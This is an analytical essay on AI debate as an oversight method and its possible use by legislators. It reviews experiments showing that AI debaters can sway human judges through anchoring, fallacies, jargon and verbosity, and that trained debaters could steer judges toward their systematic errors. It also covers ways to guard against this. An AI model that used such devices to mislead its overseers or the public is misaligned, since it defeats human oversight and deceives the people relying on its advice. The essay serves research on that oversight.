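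Random guessing is unlikely to explain the debate group's whole gain in accuracy, although the group started below 50% and would have improved somewhat if some judges had simply guessed again. Of the 54 judges who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. If they had been guessing, judges who started wrong and judges who started right would have switched at about the same rate, as they did in consultancy, where 16 of 39 wrong judges and 18 of 41 right ones changed their answers. Debate did move people towards the truth, but not far enough to make them reliable. Judges who held the false general belief went from 20% to only 44% correct.

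Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% accuracy when debaters could give them verified quotations from a hidden story. The participants in this experiment, by contrast, had only the debaters' word for what had happened. A legislator who hears two AI systems disagree about the results of a foreign pension reform would be in the same position unless she could check their sources.

Recording judges' prior beliefs also shows how much of their success comes from what they already knew. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods succeed. They conclude that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the AI models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

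Weaker AI models did not consistently become more accurate when they judged the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, AI judges instructed to imitate the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

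### Anchoring, fallacies, jargon and length

A debater can also exploit the way people read. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side described the case, made its argument and gave a rebuttal. In most of the debates, one side used one of four devices:

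- **Anchoring:** presenting a piece of information early so that it colours how the judge reads the rest.
- **Fallacies:** using faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a distorted version of the opponent's argument.
- **Jargon:** using technical or legal-sounding language that adds no substance.
- **Verbosity:** arguing at greater length, with an extra supporting reason.

Liu and colleagues gave the device to the truthful side in half of these debates and to the false side in the other half. Overall, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the side with the device would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Relatively few people saw each device, so none of these estimates was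 statistically significant alone, and the experiment cannot show whether one device works better than another.

Before any person saw the debates, the researchers screened them using six AI models as judges. They kept a debate only if the device had moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using it and had moved none the other way, and otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on devices selected for their effect on AI judges, and ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. But training a debater to win would involve a similar selection, so the experiment is a reasonable model of a system that has learned what works.

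A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the rhetorical device. Liu and colleagues first generated a plain debate, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal and left the other side's words unchanged. If the rewritten argument contained a false dilemma, the opponent's rebuttal still answered the original argument and could not point out the fallacy. The researchers write that presentation can sway judgments "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond", but in their debates the opposing side could not respond to the manipulation itself. Debate relies on opponents to expose such manipulation. The experiment shows that rhetoric sways people when nobody exposes it, but not how much of the effect would remain after a good reply.

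Exposing the device may help. After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. Those who correctly named the side using the device had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% named that side, so most people would need an opponent to point out the device. Participants could also explain their verdicts, and those who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Careful readers may be more likely to mention evidence, but Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that direct judges towards it, as legal scholars have proposed for courts.

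Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first but only 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may have little to do with this gap. The truthful side always spoke first in debates about two of the four stories and second in debates about the other two, and one pair of stories may have been harder to judge. Carro and colleagues presented every debate in both orders, so neither side could gain an overall advantage from speaking order.

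### Juries and the mistakes they share

The first remedy on the 2018 list was a majority vote. Carro and colleagues tested it after the fact by sorting 216 of their judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people.

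Voting itself contributed only a little of this. Individual judges in the experiments that supplied the votes were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If three people each have an independent 59% chance of being right, their majority is right 63% of the time, and with seven people the figure is 69%. On a question that misleads most people, voting makes a jury less accurate. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and larger juries do even worse. After the debate, groups in which most members held the true general belief voted correctly 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most held the false one.

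According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata's *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that systematic mistakes by judges could let a dishonest debater win. A jury could reduce this danger if its members are diverse enough to make different mistakes, but if they share a bias, a majority vote will preserve the error however large the jury is.

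*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that debaters can mislead human judges even when the judges' average accuracy is high. If people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly, training could still teach debaters to steer towards the 1% they get wrong, because debaters choose which sub-claims reach the judge. UK AISI's partial solution is to let Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, overturn the human answer on a small share of questions, set to match the assumed error rate. Alice then wins only if her argument would hold up even with that many human answers wrong. To stop Bob from overturning whichever answers suit him, the protocol uses a copy of him saved before the debate to determine which answers he would reject, and samples questions to check that he stays within his allowance.

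This works only if someone knows which questions to measure the error rate on. People may rarely be wrong about ordinary questions but often wrong about the strange ones that trained debaters would ask them. One reader of the proposal also objected that the questions bearing on any single dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to overturn the answer to every one of them and defeat an honest Alice. The same reader asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. Suggestions in reply included having larger and more expert teams spend longer on some of the questions and comparing their answers, or raising Bob's allowance until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. The second method sets the limit by what the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

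Discussion produced no clear gain in accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When people instead exchanged arguments with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

Researchers set up panels of seven AI judges, all copies of one model, and told some to hold a true belief and others a false one. The judges drifted towards the majority view, and those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing the panel size from three judges to seven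 did not reliably help.

These results fit the prediction that diversity matters more than the number of judges, but they are a weak test of it. The diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and personas, so either could explain the improvement. Carro and colleagues also did not try voting in diverse panels, although voting had worked best for people. Finally, the theory concerns debaters that search for a claim the whole jury is likely to get wrong, whereas their debaters defended assigned statements without knowing what the judges believed.

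## Whether citizens and legislators could hold AI advisers to account through debate

The experiments on debate tested ways of supervising AI systems, and none took place in a parliament or a citizens' assembly, so applying their results to politics is an inference. Debate could be used in politics in two ways. A developer could train an adviser through debate and offer the public only the finished system, which answers questions on its own. Or two advisers could argue in front of the people who have to decide, such as a parliamentary committee or a citizens' jury. Those people would be the judges, with all the weaknesses that the experiments found in human judges.

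Few authors have proposed either arrangement for democratic use, and the nearest proposals are for live argument. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) suggests that language models could replace human experts as advisers to democratic assemblies. Human experts are scarce and often hard to understand, whereas a model is available at any hour and can answer as many follow-up questions as a representative wants. Špecián relies mainly on deliberation and majority voting to catch the models' mistakes, but he also suggests having AI advisers debate each other and give dissenting opinions. He calls his work a conceptual exploration and leaves the testing to later research.

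The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk wants to revive the science court, an idea from the 1960s. As she explains in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), scientists who disagree would question one another before a randomly selected jury of citizens, who would then choose one of two policies. The format is close to a live AI debate, except that her experts are human.

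Other proposals would use AI to assist public decisions without having it debate them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that courts and Congress could question AI systems about a government agency's decision. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) would use AI to help citizens deliberate with one another. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) would let AI summarise public opinion as a guide, but never as a binding decision.

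### Choosing between two experts

Anyone who judges a live hearing faces the problem of how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other when she has no opinion of her own in the field that she can rely on. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/two-expert problem.

In an invented example, a parliamentary committee asks two AI advisers whether a bill raising the pension age from 65 to 67 would keep the state pension fund solvent for forty years. Adviser A says it would. Adviser B says the fund would run out of money after 25 years. After an hour of argument, the disagreement comes down to what share of people aged 65 and 66 would keep working. A expects 70%, citing a similar reform abroad. B expects 40% and says many of the others would claim disability benefits, which come out of the same fund.

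Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a layperson can find out whether it is true, and esoteric if only an expert can. The committee can check in the law whether the fund pays disability benefits, so a statement about that is exoteric. A claim that results from a foreign labour market also apply to this one is esoteric. Goldman expects esoteric statements to make up a large part of any expert's argument.

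Goldman then distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a layperson's belief. In direct justification, she has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, she infers which expert knows more from the way they argue. If B answers every point that A raises, and A never answers the point about disability benefits, the committee has some reason to think B is better informed, even if it cannot assess the answers. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are. Language models reply quickly and fluently whether or not they are right, so the committee can learn almost nothing from their fluency.

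Argument is only one of Goldman's five sources of evidence. The table applies all five to the invented committee.

| Source of evidence | What the committee could look at | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The debate itself | Polish can pass for expertise |
| Agreement from other experts | Other AI models, human actuaries | They may all have relied on the same forecast |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Independent tests of each adviser | The committee must decide which testers to trust |
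| Interests and biases | Who built each adviser and who pays for it | A supplier may influence a model in ways that outsiders cannot see |
| Track record | Earlier forecasts and what happened | A forty-year forecast takes forty years to check |

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these sources, because a claim that only experts can assess at first can later become one that anyone can check. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the city could see for themselves. Evidence about experts' interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

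In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) replies that a layperson cannot apply these criteria without the expertise she lacks. Most economists may side with A, for example, and their agreement counts for more if they reached it independently. But researchers in every field properly rely on one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. Levy also expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts who have no training in debate. In long-running disputes, both sides can usually produce people with excellent credentials. He concludes that people use such criteria to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to its graduates, so someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions will be misled further by applying the same criteria.

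Levy proposes changing the surroundings in which people judge, so that the signs of reliability they use match actual reliability. A hearing with good rules could be part of this, so his argument counts more against leaving citizens to sort out rival experts alone than against organised debate. Matching the debaters would also help with his worry about polish, because if A and B are equally skilled, the committee has more reason to attribute a difference in their performance to the strength of their cases.

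Disagreement between the advisers also changes how much the committee should defer to either of them. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that people should treat a reliable AI system's output as a strong reason to weigh alongside their own, and should not defer to it when a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees. A committee that hears A and B contradict each other therefore cannot simply accept what either adviser says. It has to examine their dispute, which is useful only if the dispute contains something the committee can judge.

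### Reducing the dispute to checkable points

Debate is meant to narrow a large question to a small one that the judge can answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that this always works. Their co-author Geoffrey Irving also co-wrote the original debate proposal. They write about AI systems that do safety research, and they focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Breaking such a task into parts often produces parts that need the same kind of judgement. A researcher may have to decide how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another, just as the committee has to decide how much the foreign reform reveals about its own bill.

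Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a question still helps if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They call it an open question whether people can do this in safety research. The committee has probably gained something, since "Will 70% or 40% keep working?" is easier to think about than a forty-year model of the fund. But answering it still means forecasting human behaviour, and committee members may have little evidence besides what the advisers tell them. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who judged debates under that condition were only a little more accurate than guessing.

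The committee then has to put the parts back together. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, whereas many conclusions rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence that can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose A cites ten studies showing that people work longer when the pension age rises, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption about older workers' health, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance is one in five. B can point out the shared assumption, and the committee can understand the objection, but its members would still have to decide how much to discount the studies.

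Some disputes do break down into small checks. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a layperson can use such checks to verify a single AI adviser's claims. In one example, a conference organiser looks for conflicts in a schedule by checking its requirements at random, which has a known chance of exposing a conflict whatever the adviser says. More checks make a false claim less likely to be accepted, but each check also adds a chance that a true claim will be rejected because of human error. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, fifty checks reduce the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim to 36%, even if the adviser answers every question well.

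Parts of the pension dispute fit this method, such as whether A's spreadsheet adds up and whether it follows the text of the bill, but the forecast of who will keep working does not fit, because no quick check has a known chance of exposing a bad forecast. Zhang and colleagues also limit their method to statements that are definitely true or false, which excludes any claim that the reform is fair.

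### Who supplies the debaters and frames the question

If one debater is a much stronger system than the other, its victory may show only that it argues better. The simplest way to match the debaters is to use two copies of one model, as most AI debate experiments have done, but the copies also share their mistakes.

Suppose a committee has no idea whether a claim is true, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time says that it is. The committee should then be 80% confident. If another equally good adviser independently reaches the same answer, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and confidence rises to 94%. If the second adviser merely copies the first, confidence should stay at 80%, however many copies agree. Goldman's discussion of experts who follow a leader shows that even an imperfect follower adds no evidence by agreeing if they are just as likely to go along with the leader's mistakes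 as with the leader's correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to be especially prone to shared error, because they may share weights, training data and a training process.

A debate between two copies of the same model can still be useful, because each copy's role is to dispute the other's case. If the model can recognise a flaw in A's case, B has every reason to expose it. But the debate may miss errors that both advisers accept. If both learned from the same official forecast that wages will grow by 1.5% a year, the committee may never hear that the figure is doubtful. The committee could reduce this risk by using models from different suppliers, though these may have learned from much of the same text, and by asking a human actuary to examine the assumptions that both sides accept.

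Assigning sides can also make a settled question look open. Pamuk argues that public disagreement among scientists shows people how far the disagreement extends. They hear scientists argue about many things, but not about whether vaccines work at all. This is informative because few scientists will defend a hopeless position. But an AI model assigned to oppose a claim will usually find something to say against it. A committee would therefore need to keep the 2018 rule that allowed both debaters to give the same answer.

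Špecián sees an advantage in advisers that have no careers to protect and no industry ties of their own, but he warns that their outputs still reflect values acquired in training. The companies that supply them do have interests, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that even when both sides in a dispute have equally capable systems, these companies could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue. If a company that sells private pensions supplied both A and B, the committee might hear a lively argument about the retirement age but nothing about raising employers' contributions.

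Whoever writes the question has similar power. Revel and Pénigaud point out that opinion polls ask people to choose among fixed answers, although most policy problems are open-ended and the wording is itself a choice. A hearing on whether one reform keeps the fund solvent leaves out every other reform. Letting the opposition choose one of the advisers and propose its own questions would make the contest more genuine, and so would letting the jury add questions.

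### Hearing both sides

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what happens when people hear only one side. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In each conversation, one human or AI persuader tried to change a person's view of a policy or, in the last experiment, to persuade them to donate to charity. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

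The AI systems shifted people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The elite debaters shifted it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. In the last experiment, AI increased donations more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote and how quickly. They wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its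 claims that were wrong.

Nobody argued back against the AI systems, so these results don't show that AI would mislead people in a debate, only what an opponent would have to overcome. B could tell the committee which of A's claims are false, but may not have time to answer them all if A makes 37, roughly the average for an unrestricted AI conversation. A live hearing would therefore need a strict limit on length, like the one that Kenton and colleagues needed when they trained a critic. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that fading helps little if the vote takes place the same week.

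A committee or jury can insist on hearing both advisers for as long as it needs. In 2022, a British citizens' jury on editing the genes of human embryos spent four days hearing experts and deliberating, according to Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?*. Most citizens will never take part in such a hearing. Someone who asks a chatbot about the pension bill at home is more like a participant in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments than a judge in a debate. Citizens who did not attend a hearing would have to trust the jury's verdict, and Levy would expect them to trust it only if they already trusted the institution that convened the jury.

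### The facts and the choice of who pays

A debate can establish the figures in a pension dispute and correct misleading ones, but it cannot establish who ought to pay for a shortfall. Suppose the committee settles the factual dispute and concludes that the fund will be short by €10 billion a year even with the reform. If the country has 25 million workers and 10 million pensioners, the government could charge each worker €400 more a year or pay each pensioner €1,000 less. It could also raise the pension age again, which would put the cost on people in their late sixties, and most heavily on those too ill to work.

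*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* holds that choices of this kind need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply, however capable. AI could still identify who would gain and who would lose under each option. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the inference that someone who knows better has the right to rule. Experts have sometimes made this distinction themselves. *Judging the Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that in 1801 the French government asked a committee of engineers to choose between two canal tunnels. The engineers replied that they were not qualified to make the final decision and sent back majority and minority opinions.

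The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who first suggested a science court, wanted to settle the facts before discussing values. Pamuk rejects this strict division because she thinks people cannot debate the science separately from the policy it will serve. The pension example supports her. A might call the fund solvent if it survives in half of all simulated futures, and B only if it survives in 95% of them. Both could be right by their own standards, and how much risk pensioners should bear is a question of values. The committee could set the standard before the hearing, but it would first have to notice that defining "solvent" involves a value judgement. Pamuk would instead let jurors use their political beliefs and choose a policy. This makes the value judgement open, but nobody could then tell from the verdict whether the jury accepted the winning side's facts or shared its priorities.

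### How courts handle expert witnesses

Lay jurors already judge between experts in court, but a judge first decides which expert testimony they may hear. Goldman describes how American judges make this decision for scientific testimony. From 1923 to 1993, the test was whether the method behind the testimony was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court then replaced this test with a set of criteria that still includes general acceptance, along with peer review and publication. Judges screen testimony partly because they expect jurors to be influenced by whatever they hear.

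A parliament could screen AI advisers by admitting only those that had done well on pension questions with known answers. It would then rely on the people who designed the test, as a court relies on the scientific community. Levy would call this extending trust, which is reasonable if the testers deserve it.

Courts also show how lay judgement of experts can go wrong. Jurors cannot do their own research into a witness's track record. A witness who regularly appears for one side has a financial interest in giving strong testimony for it. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, adds that adversarial legal systems create a market for witnesses with a convincing manner. The use of expert testimony therefore shows that societies accept lay judgement of experts, but not that jurors usually believe the right expert.

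A committee could easily borrow a rule from the courts, where the side with the burden of proof loses if it fails to convince. The members could decide in advance that if neither adviser makes a convincing case, they will keep the current pension age or seek more evidence. Without such a rule, they may feel obliged to choose between two arguments they do not understand.

### Consequences for the adviser and its supplier

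Rost adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's division of accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. A public debate can provide some transparency and answerability, since the advisers have to state their reasons and respond to challenges, but it provides no sanctions. Losing a debate during training changes the model, whereas losing a hearing has no consequences unless someone arranges them. If the committee finds that A misled it but consults the same system the following month, it hasn't held anyone to account.

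A human expert can lose a job or a reputation, but the consequences for an AI adviser have to fall on its supplier, which could lose its contract, pay a penalty or have to correct the model before parliament uses it again. Legislatures can delegate work to central banks and regulators because they can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. Rost's argument suggests that monitoring becomes unreliable when an adviser understands the legislature far better than the legislature understands it. A committee that penalised the losing supplier in each debate might punish the one whose adviser was right, and suppliers would learn to build systems that please committees.

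Rost is mainly concerned with AI systems that would hold governing authority, whereas a legislature can still ignore or dismiss an adviser. It can also base sanctions on outcomes instead of on who won the debate. The committee could require A and B to predict what percentage of 65-year-olds will be working one year after the reform. If A predicts 70% and the figure is 45%, legislators can see the error without being economists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ended. Parliament could similarly test advisers on foreign pension reforms whose results became known only after the advisers' training data ended.

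An adviser with a good record of predicting next year's employment may still be wrong about the fund in forty years. Suppliers also replace their models often, so a good record may belong to a system that is no longer in use. Penalties would have to apply to the supplier even after it replaces the model.

When an AI adviser was trained through debate but now answers alone, the public has no debate to watch or judge. Citizens and legislators could still ask the supplier who judged the training debates, what questions the debates covered and how often the judges were wrong. They could also test the finished system on questions with known answers. But they would have to take its reliability on trust unless the law required the supplier to reply and someone could withdraw the system if the answers were poor.
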